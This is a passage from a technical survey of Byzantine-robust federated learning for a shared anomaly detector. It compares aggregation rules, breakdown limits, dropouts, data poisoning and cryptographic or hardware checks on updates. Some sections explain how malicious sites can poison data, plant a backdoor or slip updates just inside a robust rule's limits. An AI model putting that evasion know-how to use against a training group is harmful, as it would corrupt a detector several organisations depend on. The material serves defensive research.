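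*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists values for several other rules, including centred clipping, which starts from an estimate of the average and reduces the influence of any update that lies more than a set distance from that estimate. For ten sites, the formulas in the two papers give the following values.

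| Rule | Proven κ, one faulty site | Proven κ, three faulty sites |
|---|---|---|
| Best value any rule could have | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 7.9 |
| Centred clipping | 1.0 | 14.4 |
| MultiKrum (m = n − f) | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| Geometric median | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| Krum | 6.6 | 10.2 |

Apart from the first row, the numbers are upper limits, so a lower number means a stronger guarantee but not necessarily a better rule. Bareilles and colleagues also proved lower limits. With one faulty site, the true value is between 0.8 and 6.6 for Krum and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum. These ranges overlap, so the proofs do not show which rule is better, though MultiKrum generally does better in experiments.

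The guarantees are also loose for any particular false report. In the ten-site example, the nine remaining honest reports have a mean of 6.2 and a standard deviation of 2.8. With a κ of 5.1, the median could differ from that mean by up to 6.3 under the guarantee, but the report of 404 makes it differ by only 0.7.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* that the worst-case error of both medians and the trimmed mean grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of parameters. A model with 10,000 parameters can therefore have a hundred times the error of a model with one.

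Zhu and colleagues instead used recent statistical methods that avoid this growth in the error attackers cause. One of them, filtering, finds the direction in which the updates vary most and gives less weight to those furthest out along it. It can tolerate up to half of the sites being faulty, but its basic form takes computing time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Zhu and colleagues say that faster solvers can avoid this. Their analysis assumes that every site draws its records from the same distribution, so it does not show what happens when sites differ.

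### Why different data lower the limit

A bound based on the variance of honest updates is useful only if that variance is small. Earlier theory often assumed that it never exceeds a fixed number, G². Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that this fails even for simple models, and used a weaker condition:

average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over honest sites ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖².

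Here gᵢ is the gradient of honest site i, and ḡ is the average of the honest gradients. G measures the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where ḡ is zero. B measures how quickly disagreement can grow as the model moves away from that point.

An example in the paper uses two honest sites and a model with one parameter, θ. One site's gradient is θ. The other site's only record does not affect θ, so its gradient is always zero. The average gradient ḡ is θ/2, and each site's gradient differs from it by θ/2. The disagreement is therefore θ²/4, which has no upper limit but always equals ‖ḡ‖². The sites therefore satisfy the condition with G = 0 and B = 1.

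Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a bounded error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The right-hand side is the breakdown point. It equals the familiar one half only when B is zero.

| B | Breakdown point | Faulty sites tolerated among ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1 |

Once B reaches about 2.8, ten sites cannot tolerate even one faulty member.

The proof relies on two situations that the aggregator cannot distinguish. Suppose up to three of ten sites may be faulty. Three sites pull the shared threshold strongly towards 14, and three pull it strongly towards 5. The other four pull it weakly towards 5 because they have few records of the behaviour in question.

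If the three strong sites at 5 are sending false updates, the best threshold for the honest sites is close to 14, since the four weak sites hardly affect it. If the three sites at 14 are sending false updates, the best threshold is 5. The aggregator receives the same ten updates in both cases, so any threshold it outputs will be off by about 4.5 or more in one of them. The four weak sites give the honest sites a majority of seven, but they do little to show which group of three is honest.

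A small B rules this situation out because it limits how much honest sites can differ in how strongly they pull on the threshold. With three faulty sites in ten, B must be no more than about 1.15 to rule it out. Above that, the two candidate thresholds can be arbitrarily far apart, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

Below the breakdown point, some error is still unavoidable. Its lower limit is proportional to

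G² × f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

With three faulty sites in ten, the fraction is 0.75 if B is 0 and 3 if B is 1. More records per site would reduce this error if all sites drew on the same source, but they do not reduce it here because G reflects real differences between the sites. The proof covers models with a single, well-defined best setting. Neural networks are a wider class that includes harder problems, so using them does not avoid the limit.

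The combining rules in use may tolerate fewer faulty sites than the breakdown point allows. Allouah and colleagues' guarantee for training with a real rule requires κB² < 1. If B = 1, κ must be below 1, and with one faulty site in ten, only the trimmed mean, of the rules in the earlier table, has a proven value that low. If B = 2, κ must be below 0.25, and no rule in the table has a proven value that low, although one faulty site in ten is still below the breakdown point. The rules might still work in that case, but this proof doesn't guarantee it.

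A group will also struggle to work out its own B, because the condition covers every possible setting of the model. In an experiment, Allouah and colleagues estimated B by training a model without any faulty sites, then measuring the disagreement at 101 points on a straight line between that model and a distant one. A real group can't train that first model because it does not know which sites to leave out.

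### A test with one digit per site

Allouah and colleagues tested the limit on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Ten honest sites each held images of a single digit, so their data differed about as much as possible. They added between one and nine faulty sites, which sent their gradients with the sign reversed, and trained a simple classifier for 500 steps. They tried the trimmed mean, Krum and both kinds of median, each after a preliminary step called nearest-neighbour mixing.

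All four rules failed when about a quarter of the sites were faulty, well short of one half. The paper's main text puts the failure above a quarter, which would mean four faulty sites out of 14, but its appendix puts it below a quarter, which would mean three out of 13. By the formula, a breakdown point of a quarter corresponds to a B of about 1.4.

Sign reversal is a crude attack, and a better one might succeed with fewer sites. But the one-digit split is harsher than most real differences between organisations. In another test by the same researchers, seven honest sites each held a single data point and three more sites were faulty. Training with mixing and a trimmed mean still converged under four kinds of attack. The number of faulty sites a group can tolerate therefore depends heavily on the task, and the operators of an intrusion detector can't determine their own limit from either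 result.

### Averaging before combining

If honest updates differ too much, the aggregator can make them more alike before it applies a robust rule. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proposes randomly shuffling the updates, dividing them into small groups called buckets, averaging each bucket, and applying the robust rule to the averages.

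Suppose the aggregator groups the ten thresholds into buckets of two and averages each bucket. If the 404 is paired with the remaining 4, and the 14 with a 5, those buckets average 204 and 9.5. If the other three average 5, 5.5 and 6, the median of the five averages is 6. This is closer to the honest mean of 6.2 than the median without buckets, 5.5, partly because the unusual site now has some influence.

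The drawback of bucketing is that one false update corrupts the average of its whole bucket. If the faulty sites all fall into different buckets of two, their share doubles, because the number of contaminated values stays the same while the total halves. Wang and colleagues explain that a rule with a breakdown point of one half then has a breakdown point of only a quarter. With ten sites, it could tolerate two faulty sites instead of four. If three sites are faulty, there is a two in three chance in every round that they land in different pairs and so corrupt three of the five averages.

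Random buckets may also fail to make the honest updates more alike, because averaging changes nothing if the shuffle happens to pair each site with one that sent the same value. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) notes that faulty sites can do the most damage in such rounds, and proposes a deterministic alternative called nearest-neighbour mixing. The aggregator replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule.

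On the ten thresholds, with one false report of 404 and f = 1, mixing recovers the honest mean exactly. The nine reports closest to any honest value are the nine honest ones, so mixing replaces each honest value with their mean, 6.2. The 404 becomes 50.7, and the median of the new list is 6.2. If all ten sites are honest, however, mixing has much the same flaw as trimming. Nine of the ten averages leave out the 14, so the median of the mixed values is 5.1, while the true mean is 6.

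*Fixing by Mixing* reports that mixing estimated the honest sites' average more accurately than bucketing throughout its training experiment. The proof of mixing's benefit covers fewer cases. According to Wang and colleagues, mixing improves a rule's guarantee when the faulty share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth. If one site in ten is faulty, κ would have to be above 8, but every rule in the earlier table has a proven κ below 8. Mixing also requires calculating the distance between every pair of updates, which takes little computation for ten sites but a great deal for thousands.

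### Recent rules

Wang and colleagues found a bias in centred clipping. The rule limits the pull of a distant update but never removes it, so faulty sites that all push in one direction shift the result. In a test with 19 sites, nine of them faulty, centred clipping drifted away from the true honest average even when it started there. Their own rule, truncated-quadratic aggregation, discards any update outside the radius, and it converged towards the honest average in the same test.

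The formula in the paper gives a radius of about 8.5 for the ten thresholds if the aggregator starts from the honest mean of 6.2. The new rule keeps the honest 14, which is 7.8 away, and drops the 404, so the result remains 6.2. Centred clipping would move to 7.1 in its first step. But a malicious site that reported 14.6, just inside the radius, would also move the new rule's result to about 7.1. The calculation also favours the new rule because the formula uses the honest average and variance, which a real aggregator can only estimate. Wang and colleagues provide a method for estimating them and report that the rule still works if the aggregator assumes that about half of the sites are faulty.

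Colluding sites can exploit rules like Krum by sending nearly identical updates, which makes each of them look typical. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) addresses this by giving each update two scores. The first is higher when the update is close to others, ignoring its f − 1 nearest neighbours and its f furthest. The second is lower when the update and its nearest neighbours are suspiciously alike. The aggregator multiplies the two scores, drops the f updates with the lowest results, and averages the rest, weighted by their combined scores.

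Ergisi and colleagues report that their rule kept models usable in image tests with very different sites, where other defences failed. The rule could also penalise honest sites that are alike. With f = 2, each of the four honest sites at 5 would have a nearest neighbour with the same value and so get a weight of zero. Updates with a million parameters rarely match this closely, so the problem should be smaller for full models than for single thresholds.

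An aggregator can also keep its rule secret and choose a different one at random each round. *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) showed that this reduces the damage from the worst case to an average over the possible rules. Organisations that run a detector together may find it hard to keep the rule secret from one another.

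### What a bounded average error leaves unprotected

Allouah and colleagues measure success by the shared model's average error on the honest sites' training records. For an anomaly detector, those records consist mostly of normal activity and usually include no traffic from the malware an attacker plans to use. A model can therefore have the lowest possible average error and still contain a backdoor that makes it treat this malware's traffic as normal.

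A small change in the threshold can be enough to hide an attack. When the 404 moved the median threshold from 5 to 5.5, the result moved closer to the honest mean, so the rule did well by the usual standard. But an attack that scores 5.3, which would have raised an alarm at every site under the old threshold, now raises none. A faulty site can also push in the same direction in every round, and Wang and colleagues found that the bias in centred clipping compounds over rounds in this way.

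A stricter rule would discard more of these small changes, but also more honest information. A site that plants a backdoor and a site with unusual but harmless traffic both send updates that few other sites' updates resemble, and a median can erase any behaviour that only a minority of sites observe. Some defences test each update on clean records that the aggregator holds, instead of relying on agreement between sites. This test exposes a backdoor only if those records include the traffic the attacker chose.

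## How dropouts, corrupted data and arbitrary updates differ in their effect on the model

Robust combining rules assume that a faulty site may send any update, but many faults are milder, such as a site dropping out or training correctly on corrupted data. The rules also discard some information from honest sites, so whether they are worth using depends on how much more harm arbitrary updates do than these milder faults.

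### Three faults in one training run

Suppose ten companies train a detector by federated averaging, and only one of them runs a large backup every night. Halfway through training, something goes wrong at that company.

If the only company whose data includes backups loses its connection, the aggregator receives nine updates instead of ten and can identify which company is missing. The remaining training rounds include no data on backups, so the model gradually loses what it had learned about them, and the detector starts to flag them as suspicious.

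If malware infects the company's machines instead, the aggregator still receives ten updates, all from the agreed training program. The model still recognizes backups but also learns to treat the malware's traffic as normal, so all ten companies may miss the malware.

If an attacker controls a site's training program, or the program is badly configured, the site's update can have any value. A careless attack or a configuration error may produce an update so large that a simple check catches it, but a careful attacker can keep the update small enough to pass. The shared model may learn a backdoor or become useless.

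*Keep It Simple* (Huang, Sohail and colleagues, 2023) tested versions of all three faults with plain federated averaging, though on image classifiers rather than anomaly detectors. Its dropout test used a weed classifier trained at three sites. When the site with the most data missed three rounds in four, accuracy fell by less than 15 per cent. Absences at either of the smaller sites reduced it by less than 5 per cent.

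They also found that failing to download the shared model did more harm than failing to upload an update. A likely reason is that a site that can't upload sends nothing, while one that misses the download keeps training an outdated model and sends in the result. A broken connection can therefore produce wrong values as well as missing ones.

To test the effect of corrupted data, researchers trained a classifier of wildlife photographs at 15 sites and measured its AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for guessing. It was about 0.90 when all sites had correct labels, 0.86 when seven sites had false labels, and 0.88 when those seven sites did not take part. Roughly half of the drop from 0.90 to 0.86 therefore came from losing the seven sites' good data, and the rest came from the false labels.

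A wrong learning rate at one site did far more damage. Huang and colleagues raised this rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, at one of six sites. The AUROC stayed at about 0.88 until the rate was 40 times too high. Beyond that point it never rose above 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The site was sending updates far larger than its data justified, even though no attacker was involved.

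### Why silence is not harmless

*MimiC* (2023) gives an example with five devices, each holding only four of ten classes of data. When some devices drop out, the updates that arrive contain nothing about two of the classes. A classifier would then fail to recognise those classes, and an anomaly detector would raise false alarms about them.

Dropouts do more harm in small groups of organisations. *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality* (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2026) points out that a phone that drops out can be replaced by another phone, but a company with unique data has no substitute. The effect also depends on timing. If a site contributes early and then crashes, later training can erase what the model learned from it, while a site that returns near the end can refresh that knowledge.

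The group may not notice the loss. In experiments on images, tables and time series, Stricker and colleagues found that missing sites often made evaluations too optimistic when sites had very different data. A site that is absent from training may also be absent from testing, so the evaluation omits the model's errors on that site's data. In the backup example, the nine remaining companies could report a very low false-alarm rate while the tenth received a false alarm every night.

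In larger groups, dropouts can have very little effect on the model's accuracy. *AuditFL* (2026) describes tests in which half of the expected updates were missing, leaving about 25 in each round. Accuracy stayed within a few tenths of a percentage point of its level in normal training, and sometimes rose slightly. With that many sites, the remaining ones probably held data similar to what was lost.

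This reassurance does not apply to sites that drop out for a reason connected with their data. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, an aggregator that closes each round after a fixed number of replies favours devices with fast connections and less data to process. A busy gateway has the most traffic to learn from, so it could miss the cutoff round after round.

An attacker can exploit dropouts. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes malicious sites that withdraw at critical stages of training, and recommends tracking dropouts over time to find them. Someone outside the group could also cut off an honest site's connection so that the finished detector raises many false alarms at that site.

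The response to a dropout can add to the harm. *Mitigating Persistent Client Dropout in Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) compares two simple responses for sites that exchange models directly. If the remaining sites keep using the missing site's last model, they in effect receive the same outdated model from it in every round, and training cannot converge. If they delete that model, they lose everything the site could have contributed.

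### Tol-FL and devices that stop

In *Failure-tolerant Distributed Learning for Anomaly Detection in Wireless Networks*, Katzef, Cullen and colleagues studied devices that go offline while training a shared detector. They were mainly concerned with the aggregator, because federated averaging stops if the aggregator fails. Their scheme, Tol-FL, spreads the aggregator's work over several devices.

1. The designer divides the devices into clusters and gives each cluster a head.
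2. Every device trains the current model on its own data, and each head averages the results from its cluster.
3. One head passes its average and its record count to the next. That head merges them with its own average, weighted by the number of records, and passes the result on.
4. The last head updates the model and sends it to all devices.

If nothing fails, the result is the same as in ordinary federated averaging, apart from rounding. If an ordinary device stops, its cluster continues without it. If a cluster head stops, the group loses that cluster, but the other clusters continue.

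The researchers trained an autoencoder on simulated radio traffic, in which the anomalies included devices that transmitted unusually often and Bluetooth devices on a network that had previously used only Wi-Fi. They also used three image datasets. In each failure test, they removed one device after 50 passes through the data, about halfway through training. The table gives the AUROC.

| Data | Scheme | No failure | Ordinary device stops | Aggregator or head stops |
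|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio traffic | Federated averaging | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Radio traffic | Tol-FL | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Federated averaging | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Tol-FL | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Federated averaging | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tol-FL | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | Federated averaging | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tol-FL | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

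Losing an ordinary device lowered scores by at most 0.03, while losing the aggregator lowered federated averaging's score by between 0.10 and 0.31. Tol-FL avoided most of that drop, but one of the rival schemes that train several models at once, FeSEM, did better on the radio traffic after a head failed. Its best model scored 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Tol-FL.

A small fall in AUROC can hide a large problem at one site. AUROC combines all the test records, so it doesn't show whether the extra errors are spread evenly or all concern the missing device's behaviour. It also doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so it doesn't show how many false alarms there are.

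The larger gap in the tests is that every failed device stops. A head that keeps running and sends wrong values would be much more dangerous. Suppose there are five clusters with 2,000 records each, and the first head reports 2 million. The other four clusters then have only 0.4 per cent of the total weight, so the first head almost entirely determines the model. The next head can't apply a median or a trimmed mean to the earlier updates, because it receives only their running average. Tol-FL makes the group less dependent on one aggregator, but it also lets several devices rewrite the model.

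### Whether arbitrary updates are worse than bad data

A site with corrupted data still runs the agreed program, so it can send only updates that some set of records would produce. Researchers disagree about how much this restriction protects the model.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in some systems it gives no protection. In these systems, each site keeps a model of its own, and a penalty discourages it from straying too far from the shared model. The proof assumes a constant learning rate and three other conditions:

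- Each site's error function is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.
- The attacker's false updates settle down to a fixed value.
- An honest site that supplies enough data ends up with the local model it wants, whatever the other sites send.

Under these conditions, if an attacker can steer the shared model to a chosen target with false updates, he can get as close as he likes to the same target with false data. The first step of the proof is that a converging series of false updates has the same effect as reporting one fixed local model in every round. The second is that the attacker can make the training program produce that local model by feeding it enough records that fit the model.

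In the earlier example of ten thresholds, a site that wanted a mean of 46 had to report 404. The site could instead leave its software unchanged and feed it invented records until it computed a threshold of 404. This works only if records can push the threshold that high. If the software rejects any record that scores above 20, the third condition fails and the equivalence no longer holds.

Poisoning data may suit an attacker better than sending arbitrary updates. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a site that poisons its data can show the others its entire data set and prove that it followed the program correctly.

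*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) describes the equivalence between corrupted data and false updates as proven for linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than neural networks. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024) extended part of the argument to neural networks in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. In a worst-case setting, they reduced a network to random guessing by poisoning as little as 1 per cent of its training records. This shows that corrupted data can make a neural network useless too, but not that it can do everything a false update can.

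With a robust combining rule, the comparison changes. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether protection against arbitrary updates is excessive for a group that expects only bad data. They showed that with f of n sites holding fully corrupted data, no method that learns from gradients can guarantee an error below the order of

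(f/n) × ζ²/μ.

Here ζ² is a limit on how much honest sites' gradients differ, and μ describes how steeply the error rises away from the best model. Even against arbitrary updates, a trimmed mean achieves the same error up to constant factors, if each site also smooths its gradients over several rounds. The result covers a class of error functions somewhat wider than the convex ones with a single best setting, but not neural networks in general.

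The same paper compares corrupting all the records at a few sites with corrupting a few records at every site. If b of the m records at each site are also false, the error grows by an amount of order (b/m) × σ²/μ, where σ² measures how much records vary within a site. This increase does not depend on how much the sites differ, so when they differ a lot, corrupting every record at one site in ten does more harm than corrupting a tenth of the records at every site.

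### A gap on new data

A model can fit its training records well and still do badly on new ones. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem, called generalisation error, by measuring how much the finished model can change if a single honest training record changes. A model that depends heavily on one record is less likely to do well on records it has not seen.

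Their main results concern a rule called SMEA, which averages the n − f updates that agree most closely. They assume that error functions are convex and smooth, and that no single record can produce a gradient above a fixed size. Apart from constants, faulty sites add the following amounts to the model's sensitivity:

- f/(n − f) if they have bad data
- at least √(f/(n − 2f)) if they send arbitrary updates and make up at least a third of the group.

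With four faulty sites out of ten, these come to 0.67 and 1.41. The gap widens as the faulty share approaches one half.

A version of the attack in their proof shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the model has one parameter, and three honest sites each push it up by 1 while three others each push it down by 1, so the honest average is zero. Four malicious sites each push it up by about 2.06. The rule averages the six updates that agree most closely, which are now the four false ones and two of the honest upward ones, so the parameter moves up by 1.71.

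The lying sites also watch the other updates. If one honest record changes, they start sending very large values, which the rule discards, and the parameter stays close to zero. Changing a single record therefore changes where the model ends up. A site with bad data can't react this way, because it chose its data before training began and, in this example, no record could make it push the parameter by more than 1.

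The papers reach different conclusions because they study different situations. Boudou and colleagues explain that the 2022 equivalence covers training without a robust rule, where nothing limits either kind of attack. The 2024 result shows that both faults can do equal harm to the search for the best model, but it assumes that honest sites collect new records in every round, so the model can't become too dependent on a particular record. Boudou and colleagues assume a fixed set of records collected beforehand, which is closer to the situation of a company that trains on stored logs.

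The gap may still be small in practice. The proof uses a constructed problem in which each site has only one record. It also covers only groups where at least a third but fewer than half of the sites are faulty, which for ten sites means exactly four. In a simulation of the same problem with 15 sites, arbitrary updates were more harmful for every number of faulty sites from one to seven. Boudou and colleagues could not establish whether the gap is more than a constant factor when fewer than a third of the sites are faulty.

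### When a plain mean beats robust rules

In a label-poisoning attack, a narrower case of corrupted data, the records are genuine but some of their labels are false, as when a user marks spam as legitimate mail. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that a plain mean can do better in this case than rules designed for arbitrary updates.

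Researchers trained classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs at ten sites, one of which had false labels. In one version of the attack, the faulty site reversed the digit labels, so 0 became 9 and 1 became 8. When each site held a single class of images, every aggregation method lost accuracy, but the plain mean lost the least. The trimmed mean failed completely with neural networks. When the researchers instead divided the images at random, the plain mean did clearly worse than the robust rules for the simplest classifier.

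A simple model with ten parameters, one for each site's class, shows why. Each of the nine honest sites raises only the parameter for its own class, by 1. The tenth site has false labels, so it raises the first site's parameter by 1 instead of its own. The mean raises the first parameter by 0.2 and the next eight by 0.1, so the model still learns something about nine classes. A trimmed mean that cuts one value at each end discards the only nonzero value for each of those eight parameters. It raises only the first parameter, because two sites raised it and trimming removes just one of their values.

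Plain averaging still works when some labels are false because a false label can change the direction of a site's update, but the genuine record limits the update's size. Peng and colleagues write A for the largest distance between a poisoned site's gradient and the honest sites' average gradient, and ξ for the largest distance between an honest site's gradient and that average. If δ is the share of poisoned sites, the remaining error is of order δ²A² with a plain mean and δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² with a trimmed mean.

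When sites have very different data, A and ξ are about the same size, so only the δ terms matter. With one poisoned site in ten, the δ term is 0.010 for the mean and 0.016 for the trimmed mean. With four in ten, it is 0.16 for the mean and 4 for the trimmed mean. When sites have similar data, ξ is small and the trimmed mean has the advantage.

This is compatible with the 2024 result of Farhadkhani and colleagues, in which corrupted data can disturb training without limit. Peng and colleagues, however, proved that the disturbance is limited for a simple classifier called softmax regression, and they measured the disturbance in neural networks.

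*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to sites that exchange models directly with their neighbours. If one site in ten is poisoned, it may still be one of only three neighbours that send models to a particular site. The error of a robust rule depends on the share of poisoned neighbours and on how the sites are connected, while the error of a suitably weighted mean does not. In a test with a fan-shaped network, the mean outperformed all five robust rules.

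Many anomaly detectors have no labels to falsify. For an autoencoder, the nearest equivalent to false labels is attack traffic mixed in with the normal records. The mean should keep its advantage only if such traffic can't produce unusually large updates, and the proof for softmax regression doesn't show that for autoencoders.

### Which fault to plan for

If one operator runs many similar gateways and controls their software, dropouts are the most likely problem. Plain averaging can handle them if the operator records which gateways are missing and tests the model on their traffic when they return. Robust rules would add little and would need more working sites, because a group can tolerate far more sites that drop out than sites that send arbitrary updates.

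A few organisations that know one another and run agreed software have more reason to worry about bad data, for example from compromised devices behind an honest gateway. If their normal activity differs widely, a robust rule may erase behaviour that only one of them has, so a plain mean may be better. If their activity is similar, a robust rule loses little honest information and gives better protection.

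Even a group with no malicious sites needs a limit on the size of updates, because one site with the wrong learning rate can ruin the model. Rejecting an invalid update turns it into a missing one, which harms the model much less. In the *AuditFL* tests, rejected updates changed accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point, as dropouts did.

Groups of competitors, and services that anyone can join, should plan for arbitrary updates. They need a limit on update size, a robust aggregation rule, and enough honest sites for that rule to work. The rule will sometimes discard an unusual but honest update, even when nobody is attacking.

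A group can also try to limit what a malicious site can do. Boudou and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that each update follows from data the site committed to before training. An attacker could still use bad data, but could no longer send arbitrary updates or adapt its updates to those from other sites.

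## Cryptographic and hardware checks on contributions

A group can tolerate more faulty sites if it limits what a faulty site can send undetected. Robust combining rules compare updates with one another, while cryptographic and hardware checks test each update against a fixed requirement, such as a valid signature or a maximum size.

### Signatures and a shared record of messages

Signatures let receivers prove that a site sent them conflicting values, but only if they compare what they received. In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), sites post their messages on a public bulletin board, so everyone reads the same value, even if it is false. Under Thambidurai and Park's mixed-fault limit, a malicious site then raises the minimum number of sites needed by two instead of three.

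An aggregator can also send different values to different receivers, such as a model designed to make one site's update reveal its data. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) suggests that each site compute a hash (a short code that changes if the model changes) of the model it received. A committee of sites then takes a majority vote on the hashes and leaves out any site whose hash differs from the majority's.

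### Rejecting impossible values

An aggregator that can see the contributions can also reject any that no honest site would send, such as a negative count of events. As with the threshold of 4,000, this turns a wrong value into a missing one. A malicious site can still send false values that stay within the limits.

### Attested hardware

The aggregator normally can't tell whether a site ran the agreed training program. Some processors can provide evidence that it did, through a process called remote attestation. They run the program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

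1. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads it.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The aggregator checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed program.
4. The program signs its updates with a key that exists only in the protected memory, so the aggregator can reject updates from any other program.

If the hardware works as intended, a site can't alter the training code or send an invented update. A site that could otherwise fail in arbitrary ways can then only train on bad data or, if its owner unplugs the machine, send nothing. If the hash covers the program's settings as well as its code, attestation also prevents accidents such as a wrong learning rate.

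Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected memory, for example by timing the processor's operations, disturbing its voltage or tapping its connection to memory. Some of these attacks require physical access to the machine, which a malicious site already has. A site that stole a signing key could forge attestations for a program that never ran in protected memory. Manufacturers fix many of these flaws, but the aggregator has to reject chips whose software is out of date. Even a genuine attestation shows only that the agreed program ran, not that the program is free of bugs.

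### How secure aggregation hides updates

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites several attacks that reconstructed sensitive training data from updates. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the aggregator only the sum of all updates. The usual method hides each update with random numbers, called masks, that cancel out in the sum.

Suppose sites A, B and C have thresholds of 4, 5 and 6. They calculate modulo 100, so 123 becomes 23 and −17 becomes 83.

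1. Each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number: 37 for A and B, 82 for A and C, and 15 for B and C.
2. One site in each pair adds the number to its threshold and the other subtracts it. A sends 4 + 37 + 82, which becomes 23. B sends 5 − 37 + 15, which becomes 83. C sends 6 − 82 − 15, which becomes 9.
3. The aggregator adds 23, 83 and 9 to get 115, which becomes 15, the true sum.

If C loses its connection after the first step, its masks don't cancel, and the other two numbers add up to 6 instead of 9. Sites therefore exchange pieces of the secrets behind their masks in advance. If a site drops out, the others can remove the leftover masks by combining enough of these pieces.

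The sum can still reveal a lot in a small group. If nine of ten sites collude, they can subtract their own updates from the sum and recover the tenth site's update. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) says that acceptable accuracy and privacy require at least 100 to 10,000 contributors, depending on the application.

Secure aggregation also hides the individual updates that rules for protecting the model usually rely on. If one of the ten sites reports a threshold of 404 and the total is 460, the aggregator can't tell this apart from all ten reporting 46, so it can't compute a median, run Krum or filter out suspicious updates. BREA, an earlier system, runs a version of Krum on hidden updates but reveals the distance between every pair of them. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that BREA took 18.5 times as long as their own system with 250 sites.

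A malicious site can also cheat by using the wrong mask. If A adds 38 instead of 37, the sum is wrong even though A's threshold is correct. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) points out that secure aggregation alone doesn't make sites prove that their updates are correct.

### Proving a limit on a hidden update

With a zero-knowledge proof, a site can show that a number meets a condition without revealing the number. The site first sends a commitment, a code that hides the number but prevents the site from changing it later. It then proves that the committed number meets the condition. A range proof, for example, shows that the number lies between two limits.

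The range proof that Bell and colleagues use relies on sums of squares. Suppose a threshold x has to be a whole number from 0 to 20. The product x(20 − x) is negative only if x lies outside that range, so the site needs to show that

4x(20 − x) + 1 ≥ 0.

The left-hand side equals a sum of three squares whenever it is positive, but never when it is negative. For the honest site's report of 14, it is 337, which equals 16² + 9² + 0². The site commits to 14, 16, 9 and 0, and proves that these hidden numbers satisfy the equation. For a report of 404, the left-hand side is −620,543, which no three squares can add up to.

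Because the calculation is modular, a cheating site could still choose enormous numbers that wrap around and appear to satisfy the equation, so it must also prove a loose limit on their size. It could also prove a statement about one number and send another, so the systems require a proof that links the commitment to the masked update, and they check that the masks cancel correctly.

For a full update, a site can prove that every parameter is within a limit, that the update's length (the square root of the sum of the squared parameters) is within a limit, or both. The EIFFeL system can check any condition on a single update that can be written using additions and multiplications. For example, it can test whether an update points in roughly the same direction as one computed from clean public records.

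The proofs of correct training that Boudou and colleagues suggest could in principle do the same job as attested hardware without relying on a chip. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) says such proofs can establish, among other things, that a training step was executed correctly, but that systems in practice favour proving simpler statements to limit sites' computing work.

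### What the proofs cost

The table compares four systems that check limits on hidden updates. The researchers used different machines, so the times are only a rough guide.

| System | Measured by | Largest tests | Cost per site in each training round | After an invalid update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Lycklama and colleagues | 48 sites; 818,000 parameters | 155 seconds and 51–75 MB for 262,000 parameters | Abandons the round |
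| EIFFeL | Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | 250 sites with 1,000 parameters; 100 sites with 10,000 | 11 seconds and 132 MB for 10,000 parameters and 100 sites | Removes the update |
| ACORN-detect | Bell and colleagues | 500 sites with about 1 million parameters | 76 seconds and about 1 MB for 262,000 parameters | Abandons the round |
| Armadillo | Ma and colleagues | 1,000 simulated sites with 16,000 parameters | 15 seconds and 0.7 MB for 16,000 parameters | Removes the update |

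ACORN-detect added at most 5 per cent to the data each site sent. It also added computing time, which was a smaller share of the total when training was slow. For a text model with 818,000 parameters, the checks raised a site's time per round from 285 seconds to about 520. For an image model with 62,000 parameters, they raised it from 0.9 seconds to about 19.

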